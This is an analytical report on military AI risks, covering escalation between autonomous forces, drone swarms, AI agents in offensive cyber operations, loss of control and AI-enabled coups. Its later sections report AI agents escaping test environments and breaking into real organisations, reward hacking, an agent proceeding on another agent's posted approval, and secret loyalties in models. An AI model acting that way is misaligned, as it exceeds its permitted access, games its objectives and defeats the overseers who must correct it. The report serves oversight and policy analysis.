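US regulators traced the crash partly to a fund's computer program that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few other buyers had appeared. Later researchers have disputed how much the fund's order mattered,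 but the loop is a clear example of two reasonable rules working badly together.

The futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Afterwards, the stock exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices.

A flash war would be worse than a flash crash in two respects. The first is that two navies have no equivalent of the exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at the same moment. If only one navy switches off its weapons for five seconds, the other can destroy them. The second is that nobody can cancel a sinking afterwards, as they can a trade.

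In other respects, runaway escalation between autonomous forces should be harder to start than a crash caused by trading programs. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second, but a drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to reach a target 20 kilometres away, and the supply of drones is limited. The analogy with trading therefore fits missile defences, jamming and forces at close quarters much better than it fits long-range drone attacks, where commanders may have time to call the drones back if the radio link still works.

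### How reactions grow or fade

A simple model makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one that is *k* times as large. After *n* exchanges:

size of the latest action = size of the first action × *k*ⁿ

The exchange fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. The table shows the result after ten exchanges, including some cases where the two sides follow different rules.

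| How the sides respond | Size after ten exchanges |
|---|---|
| Both answer with 0.8 times the last action | 11% of the first action |
| Both answer with 1.2 times | 6.2 times the first action |
| Both intend 0.9 times, but overestimate each attack by 25% | 3.2 times |
| One answers with 1.5 times, the other with 0.6 | 59% |
| The same, after an update raises 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.5 times |

In the third case, both sides want to calm things down but still escalate, because each overestimates what the other has done. In the last case, the side that installed the update still answers every attack with a smaller one, so its system would look restrained in its own tests. Whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two multiples, and each side knows only its own.

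This happened in a harmless setting in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon were using programs to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.998 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Either rule would have been fine against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised the price by about 27% each round, until it passed $23 million.

The speed of the exchanges determines whether anyone can intervene. Ten exchanges at six-hour intervals take two and a half days, which gives leaders time to telephone each other. At six-second intervals, they take one minute. If an officer needs five minutes to work out what is happening and order a halt, fifty exchanges will have taken place by then, unless the forces run out of weapons first.

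The model leaves out such limits, and so do some of the worst scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes governments that program fixed "red lines" into fleets of tens of millions of drones. One violation triggers a response that crosses the next line, and the cascade ends in a war that kills almost everyone. No country has given software like this control of its forces. A more plausible danger is a short exchange of fire that kills people on a crewed ship and leaves two governments to decide what to do next. CNAS notes that in modern naval warfare the side that makes the first effective attack tends to win, so both governments would have a reason to act quickly.

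In the model, one side may also be able to limit escalation alone. If Blue never answers with more than half of what it suffered, the exchange fades unless Red answers with more than double what it suffered. This restraint would put Blue at a disadvantage if Red were attacking deliberately.

### What wargames have found

The best-known experiment is a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had autonomous forces. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves:

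1. The United States and Japan held exercises around disputed islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans couldn't see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
3. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.
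4. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew after some losses. The US players were considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers when the game ended.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But most of the moves in this account could have taken days, and misunderstanding seems to have done at least as much harm as speed. The players thought of uncrewed ships and aircraft as low-stakes targets, until attacks on them led to an attack on people. Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The model's *k* is unlikely to stay the same once people start dying.

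To signal resolve, players also changed how autonomous their systems were. That may not work in practice, because a rival can't see how autonomous a system is. The allies mostly kept people in charge of decisions and exposed machines to the danger. The Sasakawa account describes this arrangement as less escalatory, but the arrangement let China choose when to escalate.

This was one game with one set of players. League and Dawson (2026) warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most wargames have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support firm conclusions, and that games bias players towards action. In their small test with AI players, the two sides kept finding ways out of a crisis until the designers told one of them to settle the dispute on its own terms.

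A newer game, from Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives some reason for optimism. In late 2025, Keating played an adviser to China's president in a crisis over Taiwan. The players could activate an AI system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. Every group required human approval before the system fired, and none dropped that requirement as the crisis got worse. The game's script had the system malfunction and kill American sailors anyway, so the malfunction is not evidence of how often such systems would fail.

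The players' caution is consistent with *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which argues that leaders dislike limiting their own options and that armed forces want weapons that work. But the players were policy experts in a conference room, and a captain with missiles 40 seconds away might choose differently. The same article warns that, even if no machine fires on its own, leaders who expect to lose a fast conventional war before they have time to think may prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates to launch them.

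CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical, and concludes that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how they perceive the risk of escalation. That finding is relevant to whether leaders would start a war deliberately, but less so to the drone boats in the strait, which could surprise leaders who had perceived very little risk.

### Incidents so far

States have already seized, rammed and shot down each other's drones without going to war:

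- **2016:** China seized a US underwater drone in the South China Sea. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* records that China called it a hazard to navigation and the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned the drone within days.
- **2019:** Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.
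- **2023:** A Russian jet collided with a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. The two countries' defence chiefs spoke by telephone the next day.
- **2025:** About 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, and Russia denied having targeted Poland.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, also used large numbers of drones against each other in May 2025. They agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

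These cases support the view that the loss of a drone gives leaders a step short of bloodshed, which CNAS calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. In 2019 the absence of a crew apparently helped prevent a strike. But in all four incidents people had hours or days to choose a response, so they don't show what happens when both sides' machines react within seconds. Russian and Ukrainian drones fight each other, but the two countries are already at war, so those fights reveal little about how a war might start.

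Uncrewed systems may also make incidents more common. CNA warns that states may be more willing to take escalatory actions when none of their own people are at risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that crewed ships clash once a year, with a 1 percent chance that the clash leads to a wider conflict. If drones cut that chance to 0.1 percent per clash but lead to 20 clashes a year, the annual risk doubles to about 2 percent. Breaking Defense, reporting on CNAS's work, said that the existing rules of the road at sea and in the air often don't fit uncrewed systems. Incident agreements would need updating for the same reason.

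### Whether swarms could kill a million people

A separate worry is that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues thought this unlikely in the near term. They cited an estimate that a tiny drone with an explosive charge might cost $100. If half the attacks succeeded and delivery doubled the cost, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million, and killing a million would cost $400 million. But they doubted that anyone could produce enough suitable drones. A 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only 2,000 over the following decade.

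The first US order in 2026 was for 15 times that number. This comparison is loose because the forecast mostly concerned larger aircraft, but Ukraine's government planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 alone. The Pentagon estimates that Ukraine pays $500 to $1,500 for each, well above $100, according to DefenseScoop (2026). With the same assumptions about success and delivery, a million deaths would take two million drones and cost $2 billion to $6 billion. That is a small part of the $54.6 billion request, so cost and production no longer rule out an attack on this scale by a major power.

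The assumed 50% success rate is probably far too high. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, and their war has killed far fewer than a million people a year. Many drones miss, lose their signal or attack vehicles, and soldiers spread out and take cover. If one drone in 20 killed someone, killing a million people would take 20 million drones, which would cost $20 billion to $60 billion. People in an unprepared city would be easier to hit than soldiers, at least on the first day.

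Delivery is now a bigger obstacle than price. Most of these drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so someone has to bring them close to the city. Pilots are scarce too. If 10,000 pilots each flew ten drones a day, they would need 20 days to launch two million. In that time, people could shelter and defenders could attack the launch sites. Software that chose its own targets would remove the need for pilots, so progress in autonomy is more worrying here than a further fall in price. A country with nuclear weapons could already kill more people in an hour. The law of war plainly forbids such an attack on civilians, so the weakness is in enforcement.

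A much smaller swarm could cause a catastrophe by attacking nuclear forces. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage or destroy long-range bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Human pilots flew the drones, and Ukraine said software could take over if a drone lost its connection to the pilot. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its missile submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, and it had been at war with Ukraine for more than three years. Leaders who lost bombers this way in the first hour of a war with another nuclear power would have much more reason to fear that their missiles were next.

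## AI agents in offensive cyber operations

Until recently, human specialists made nearly all the decisions in cyber intrusions, but states have now begun to use AI agents, which can plan and carry out a long series of steps on their own. An intrusion into the computers that help run an air force can go unnoticed for months, whereas a drone attack on its bombers leaves wreckage that everyone can see within hours. The people who find the intrusion may be unable to tell whether it was spying or the start of an attack.

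### Decisions an agent can take over

A state cyber operation needs many specialists to study a network, find a way in, work out what each machine does and decide how far to go. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian operations against Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, once Russia had used up what it had prepared. AI agents would ease the shortage of specialists, because a state can run many copies of an agent at once.

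Anthropic reported an early case in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic said people still made a few important decisions, such as approving the move from studying a target to breaking in. A fully autonomous agent would make those decisions too.

| Decision | What a person would consider | How an agent could get it wrong |
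|---|---|---|
| Which machine to enter next | Who owns it and who else uses it | It follows a supplier's connection into a hospital |
| Whether to copy itself | Whether the operators can find and remove every copy | It leaves copies that nobody is tracking |
| Whether to read data or disrupt the system | What else depends on the system | It cuts a city's power to disable one radar |
| What to do when defenders notice it | How the other side will interpret its response | It hides in more machines, which looks like preparation for an attack |
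| When to stop | Whether orders or the political situation have changed | It carries on after a ceasefire |

An agent could make any of these mistakes while doing excellent technical work.

### How capable the agents are

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human steering.

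The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-defended military systems.

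At first the model could not complete a second simulation, which included industrial control equipment. A later version completed that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Epoch AI also combined about 15 tests into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). It was ahead mainly because it was much better at exploiting known flaws. Its advantage in finding new ones was less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262 percent above the 2025 average, but Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked open-source tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

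The clearer gain probably helps attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can fix a flaw without one. These results are from the first half of the year, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. In October it expanded access, in three tiers, for security professionals who pass its checks.

Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. It did not say whether the armed forces could use the model to attack anyone.

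### What the US Army is building

The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption, as quoted by Just Security. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, set up a task force in April to build AI agents for this work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that the command had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

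A board within US Army Cyber Command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that people still supervised all of the agents' work in October. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what had taken a support officer six months. The command would lose much of that gain if a person had to check every step, so the pressure to check less will be strong. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed, but he also spoke of how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

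A separate US Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, according to Army documents quoted in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). The software "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to public records cited in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026). In one example from the Army's slides, the software starts on a single laptop, searches the network for more machines and produces a version of itself for each, including an iPad and a Windows PC. The Army chose a company's bid on October 8, but the contract still had to follow, so the prototype that the slides planned for about November 23 may have been delayed.

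It is unclear how much the ECHOTRIBBLE agents would decide for themselves. A document describes their role as "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". That could mean that officers name the targets and an agent only works out how to reach them, or that the agent also decides what counts as a target, which would be far more dangerous. The Army did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing inadvertent damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

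### Rules for an agent that picks its next target

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 normally requires two senior reviews for a missile that chooses its own targets. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it would require neither review for an AI agent that chose its own targets in a computer network. The Pentagon kept that exclusion in January 2023. For more than a year afterwards, according to the AI Security Institute, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

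Separate policies on cyber operations impose some duties. By law, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation and report to them on its legal reviews of cyber weapons. A classified presidential memorandum from 2018, NSPM-13, reportedly allows the Secretary of Defense to approve many operations without seeking White House approval for each one. The law of war applies to any operation that amounts to an attack.

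No public rule specifies whether a person must choose each system an agent enters. The 48-hour notice comes after the operation, when an agent may already have made thousands of choices. Legal reviewers can examine what a conventional cyber weapon is built to do, but with an agent they would have to judge decisions it has not yet made. The classified rules may address these problems, but outsiders can't check.

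One public rule, in the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), presumed that malicious software was "high-impact" if it let AI, without human oversight, spread it, rewrite its code in risky ways or damage critical infrastructure. Agencies then had to assess the risks, test the software in realistic conditions and arrange appropriate human oversight. This rule almost certainly lapsed with the rest of the framework.

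The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention offensive cyber operations. It ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could bring back some of these safeguards. NSPM-11's general requirement that AI be controllable also applies, but ECHOTRIBBLE would have trouble meeting it because the Army wants the software to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agent in such a system could not report what it was doing or receive an order to stop, so its operators would have to build in every limit beforehand.

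No public rule requires commanders to limit an AI agent to a list of permitted machines, set a time limit and prevent it from copying itself. Supporters of the present rules can argue that commanders are already able to set these limits, and that a commander who does so has made the important decisions and can answer for them. This would be a sound way to run many operations, but it would defeat much of the purpose of an agent that finds its own way through an unfamiliar network.

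### When code spreads beyond its target

On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It was built to spread by itself and make computers unusable, and it soon reached other countries through the networks of international companies. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The drug maker Merck put its losses at around $870 million. Even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company, reported an attack. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

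NotPetya was a huge accident by the standards of cyber operations, but it fell well short of a catastrophe. The United States and the United Kingdom did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and the United States responded with sanctions.

An AI agent could do less unintended damage than NotPetya, which followed fixed instructions, because the agent could check whether a machine belonged to the intended target and leave if it did not. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, shows that careful design helps. It reached many thousands of computers but did physical damage only where it found a particular arrangement of equipment. But a barrier that stops a fixed program may not stop an agent that can look for another way in. A program that copies itself is also hard to recall, because a stop order that reaches 99 percent of 20,000 copies leaves 200 running.

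Such an accident would become a catastrophe only if several more things went wrong. Suppose two nuclear powers are close to war, and one releases an agent to disrupt the other's military railways. The agent spreads through a maintenance company's network and shuts down electricity in several cities, including some in allied countries. Hospitals lose power and people die. The government that released the agent says the blackout was a mistake, but a government planning a first strike would say the same. If the affected countries respond with missiles, that is accidental escalation, since nobody ordered the blackout.

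Governments had months to establish who was responsible for the NotPetya cyberattack. If a similar attack happened during a crisis, they might decide who was to blame within hours and assume the worst.

### When spying looks like preparation for attack

A spy who can read a military computer's files can often delete them too, so a state that finds an intruder in its network has to consider that the intruder may be preparing an attack. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) explains that this makes intrusions alarming even when states carry them out for defensive reasons, such as to learn of attacks in advance.

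US officials have interpreted some intrusions as spying and others as preparation for attack. In 2020 they learned that Russian spies had entered many government networks through software made by the company SolarWinds, including business networks of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war", although it appears to have been espionage. In 2024 US agencies concluded that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had entered power, water and transport networks to prepare to disrupt them in a conflict. The agencies reached this conclusion partly because those networks held little worth spying on. China denied involvement, and neither case led to fighting.

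The danger is greatest in systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem James Acton called "entanglement" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). For example, US satellites that warn of nuclear attack also detect conventional missile launches. A country might break into the network behind such satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, and the satellites' owner might conclude that the intruder wants to blind it before a nuclear strike. If the owner then readied its nuclear forces, the intruder would have caused an escalation it did not intend. An intrusion would also make any false alarm harder to dismiss.

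Just Security recommends that states promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems. The promise would be useful, but an agent could break it by accident. States keep the layout of these systems secret, so operators can't give the agent a complete list of machines to avoid, and often the agent can learn what a machine does only by entering it.

Agents could also make an intrusion harder to explain. Investigators could tell from Stuxnet's code what it was meant to damage. An agent might carry only general tools and a short instruction, leaving investigators to guess what it would have done next. Its operators might not know either, so even an honest assurance over a hotline would be less reliable.

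### Why cyber operations have rarely led to fighting

Cyber conflict has so far been much milder than these scenarios suggest. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* mentions "a significant number of cyberspace operations" since 2018, and none is publicly known to have started a war. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20, mostly at a low level. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) found that cyberattacks had little effect on the fighting in the early years of the war in Ukraine.

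States sometimes use cyber operations to avoid violence. In 2019, after President Trump called off a strike on Iran over the downing of a US surveillance drone, US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The public may also tolerate cyberattacks more than conventional ones. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with similar effects. States have sometimes responded to hacking with force, as when Israel bombed a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

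*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players to compare teams under different conditions. Some had a cyber weapon that could disable the opponent's nuclear command system, and some were told that their own system was vulnerable. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of being vulnerable, because overconfident players attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players who felt vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but some handed launch authority to subordinates or automated it. An AI agent that reported success too readily could add to the same overconfidence.

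Just Security acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely escalated, and attributes this partly to human operators' ability to pause, redirect or abort them. If AI agents remove that ability, past restraint is weaker evidence that operations using them won't escalate.

The risk of armed conflict also depends on the number of operations. Suppose that rivals have carried out 10,000 serious operations against each other without any armed conflict. That would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance per operation is below about 3 in 10,000. But if agents made 10,000 operations possible every year, a rate just below that limit would mean an average of almost three armed conflicts a year. The true rate is probably far lower, since states have surely run many operations that never became public. Still, a record without armed conflict at one volume can't guarantee safety at a much higher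 one. Copies of an agent also share its faults, so a mistake that one human team would make once could occur in hundreds of networks on the same day.

Faster responses could remove another source of restraint, the time it takes to identify an attacker. In a Pentagon exercise described by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, companies had to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once. One resulting Army project is developing defensive agents that respond alongside a person, and an official told DefenseScoop that they might one day respond "even autonomously". Automatically blocking an intruder carries little risk of war, but automatic counterattacks would be much riskier because attackers often work through computers in other countries, so the response could hit a bystander.

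### Warning signs for an overseer

The Federation of American Scientists recommends audit logs for high-risk cyber operations. An overseer with access to them could look for several signs of trouble:

- **Entry outside the permitted area.** Even one harmless entry into a hospital or a foreign company's network shows that the limits did not hold.
- **Missing copies.** In exercises, operators should be able to find and stop every copy, and any they miss in a test network would be harder to find in an enemy's.
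- **Fewer human choices.** If people chose 80 percent of an agent's targets in January and 20 percent in June, someone should be able to say who approved the change.
- **Looser limits without new tests.** A board that relaxes the rules after good results should test the agent again, especially if engineers have replaced the underlying model.
- **Contact with nuclear-related systems.** This should stop the operation until a senior official has reviewed it.

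Army Cyber Command's board would be well placed to see most of these signs and to halt an agent. But the command also wants the agents to succeed, and several companies' agents have escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Both are good reasons to give someone outside the command access to the same logs. The notices Congress receives would show that an operation took place, but not necessarily how many of its targets a person had chosen.

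## Loss of control over advanced military AI

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. An armed force that gives similar agents real authority could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop them. Perfectly obedient AI would also be dangerous, because a few people could use it to act without lawful authority or the agreement of soldiers.

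### How a model comes to pursue the wrong aim

Engineers train a frontier model by rewarding outputs that earn a high score, rather than writing its aims into its code. The score only approximates what they want. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a well-known example of what researchers call reward hacking. In a boat-racing game, a program learned that it could earn points by hitting the same targets over and over, so it never finished the race.

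More capable models find more elaborate shortcuts. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software, and the agent broke into the original and submitted a copy of it. Its written reasoning had included a brief question about whether this was allowed. This kind of cheating became more common during one training run, which then reinforced it.

Suppose a navy scores AI agents on how much of a strait its drones monitor. The agents should learn to position the drones well, but they could also raise their score by taking drones from another unit. They would not need to be conscious or hostile to do this. Officers would see excellent coverage and might not ask where the extra drones came from.

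Training can also create a habit that is useful in one setting and harmful in another. OpenAI trained some agents to work in teams, and believes this is why agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages. Similarly, a model trained to keep working through enemy jamming might keep working when its own operators cut the link on purpose.

### The escapes from test environments

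Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They had told the models to break into simulated targets and had left off some of the safeguards used in the public versions.

At OpenAI, agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to find answers to test questions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents already had the answer they needed but kept going for days because they wrongly concluded that the grading software required more.

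The agents also took direction from each other. One agent held back because its instructions did not cover a real company's systems, then proceeded when another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise.

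The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased newer model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The rate of about one run in 23,500 is also a poor guide to other settings, because it depended on the configuration mistake.

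The companies interpret their incidents differently. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and mostly blames operational failures. OpenAI says its models were misaligned with their assigned tasks and calls the incident a "warning shot". In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models had also taken unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

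None of these were military systems, and both companies stopped their tests once they understood what was happening. But OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. Anthropic did not find its earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July. A crisis between nuclear powers could be over in 11 days, and operators cannot correct a system if they do not know anything is wrong.

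The tests resembled military hacking more than ordinary chatbot use. A military cyber unit would also tell its agents to break into computers, and would have to remove the safeguards that make public models refuse. The unit could keep other protections, though. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

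The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can cross boundaries without anyone telling them to. They are much weaker evidence about how often a closely monitored military agent would do so, and they don't show that such an agent would try to take control of weapons.

### Why military agents would be harder to contain

Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's incident and published a report. Secrecy would make it much harder to learn from incidents this way in a military programme. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that classification rules can limit publication and international collaboration.

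Secrecy also keeps people in the same organisation from sharing what they know. One OpenAI team saw early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant those signs were. In a classified programme, someone who notices a warning sign may not be allowed to describe it to the person who could interpret it.

Enemies would also try to mislead military agents. Anthropic's models acted on a false belief about where they were that arose by accident. Armed forces may use the same software in exercises and operations, so an enemy could try to make an agent mistake one for the other. An enemy inside the network could also post a false go-ahead, like the message that led OpenAI's agent to continue.

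Armed forces also want systems that keep working under attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act with its communications cut, faster than a commander can intervene and alongside allies' systems. Designers can build a system so that no single failure disables it, but then there may be no single place to switch it off. For example, a group of drones might reassign the work of any drone that stops responding. If an officer shuts down three faulty drones, the group may treat them as combat losses and send three more to do the same job.

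Agents are also likely to gain authority over time, because officers who rarely reject their requests check fewer of them. A rival that automates faster gives commanders another reason to stop checking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned about loss of control as AI systems took on more command functions.

The navy's surveillance agents could cause a catastrophe if several things went wrong at once. Suppose two nuclear powers agree to pull back from the strait, and headquarters orders half the drones home. This would lower the agents' coverage score, so they take over another unit's drones. The rival counts more drones than before, some of them near its missile submarines, and decides the agreement was a trick. Headquarters truthfully denies it but can't explain the drones, and the rival puts its nuclear forces on alert.

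Such accidental escalation would require weak access controls, a unit that didn't notice its drones were missing, and a rival that assumed the worst. Simply counting the drones might prevent it.

### Who can stop a faulty model

NSPM-11 requires that military AI be controllable and that no company be able to disable a system that forces depend on. Both requirements can be met if the government, but not the vendor, can stop a system. This makes the government responsible for stopping a faulty model, but the memo does not name anyone to do it.

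The White House justifies the limit on vendors by calling for a supply chain that "cannot be severed in times of conflict". In a court filing that AFP described in The News, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change the model's behaviour during a war if it thought its "red lines" were being crossed. Defense One (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also objected that Anthropic's position creates unpredictability. These are reasonable concerns, and an enemy might also find a way to use a vendor's off switch.

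According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can neither see what its models are doing nor shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them. It added that the Pentagon can test the models beforehand. If Anthropic is right, the clause in NSPM-11 mostly confirms how its classified deployments already work.

The table shows who might be able to stop a faulty model in a typical military deployment. Actual arrangements will vary.

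| Who | What they could stop | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One drone or one task | A lost radio link, or other copies that the operator can't see |
| Network administrators | Every copy on their own network | Copies elsewhere, or having to wait for permission during a battle |
| Commander | All use of the model in one unit | Late or incomplete reports, or no other way to do the work |
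| Pentagon leadership | All military use of the model | Dependence on a model with no ready replacement |
| Vendor | Nothing directly in a classified deployment, by Anthropic's account | No view of the fault, and no power to act without government approval |

Dependence on one model may be the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. People who spoke to Defense One in February said it could take 12 months or longer to replace Anthropic's technology. A defence secretary who learned of a serious flaw in such a model would have to choose between using it anyway and doing without it until a replacement was ready. NSPM-11's push to buy from several vendors would help, as long as the replacement does not have the same flaw.

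In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen takes the memo's standard to mean that agencies can cut off a system as soon as it goes wrong, but the memo's text is less definite. The memo defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The definition covers degraded performance and lost data, but might not cover a model that performs very well while pursuing the wrong aim.

After its own incident, OpenAI adopted a firmer rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A military headquarters could use the same rule for planning software. The rule would be riskier for a ship's missile defences, because an enemy could set off false alerts to make the crew switch the defences off.

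### Soldiers who can refuse

A system that always obeys its operators would solve most of these problems, but it could create another. People who try to seize power illegally have always needed a lot of help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, technicians have to cut communications, and officials have to carry out the new leaders' orders. Any of them can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup needs. They describe three ways this could become possible:

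- Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to find.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

AI would not have to replace a whole army, since some coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

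Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has warned that a single leader could command an army of 10 million drones, according to Business Today (2026). Human soldiers, by contrast, can question or refuse unlawful commands. The Decoder reports that his main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". It also reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition.

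Troops have stopped coups before by refusing orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its members refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

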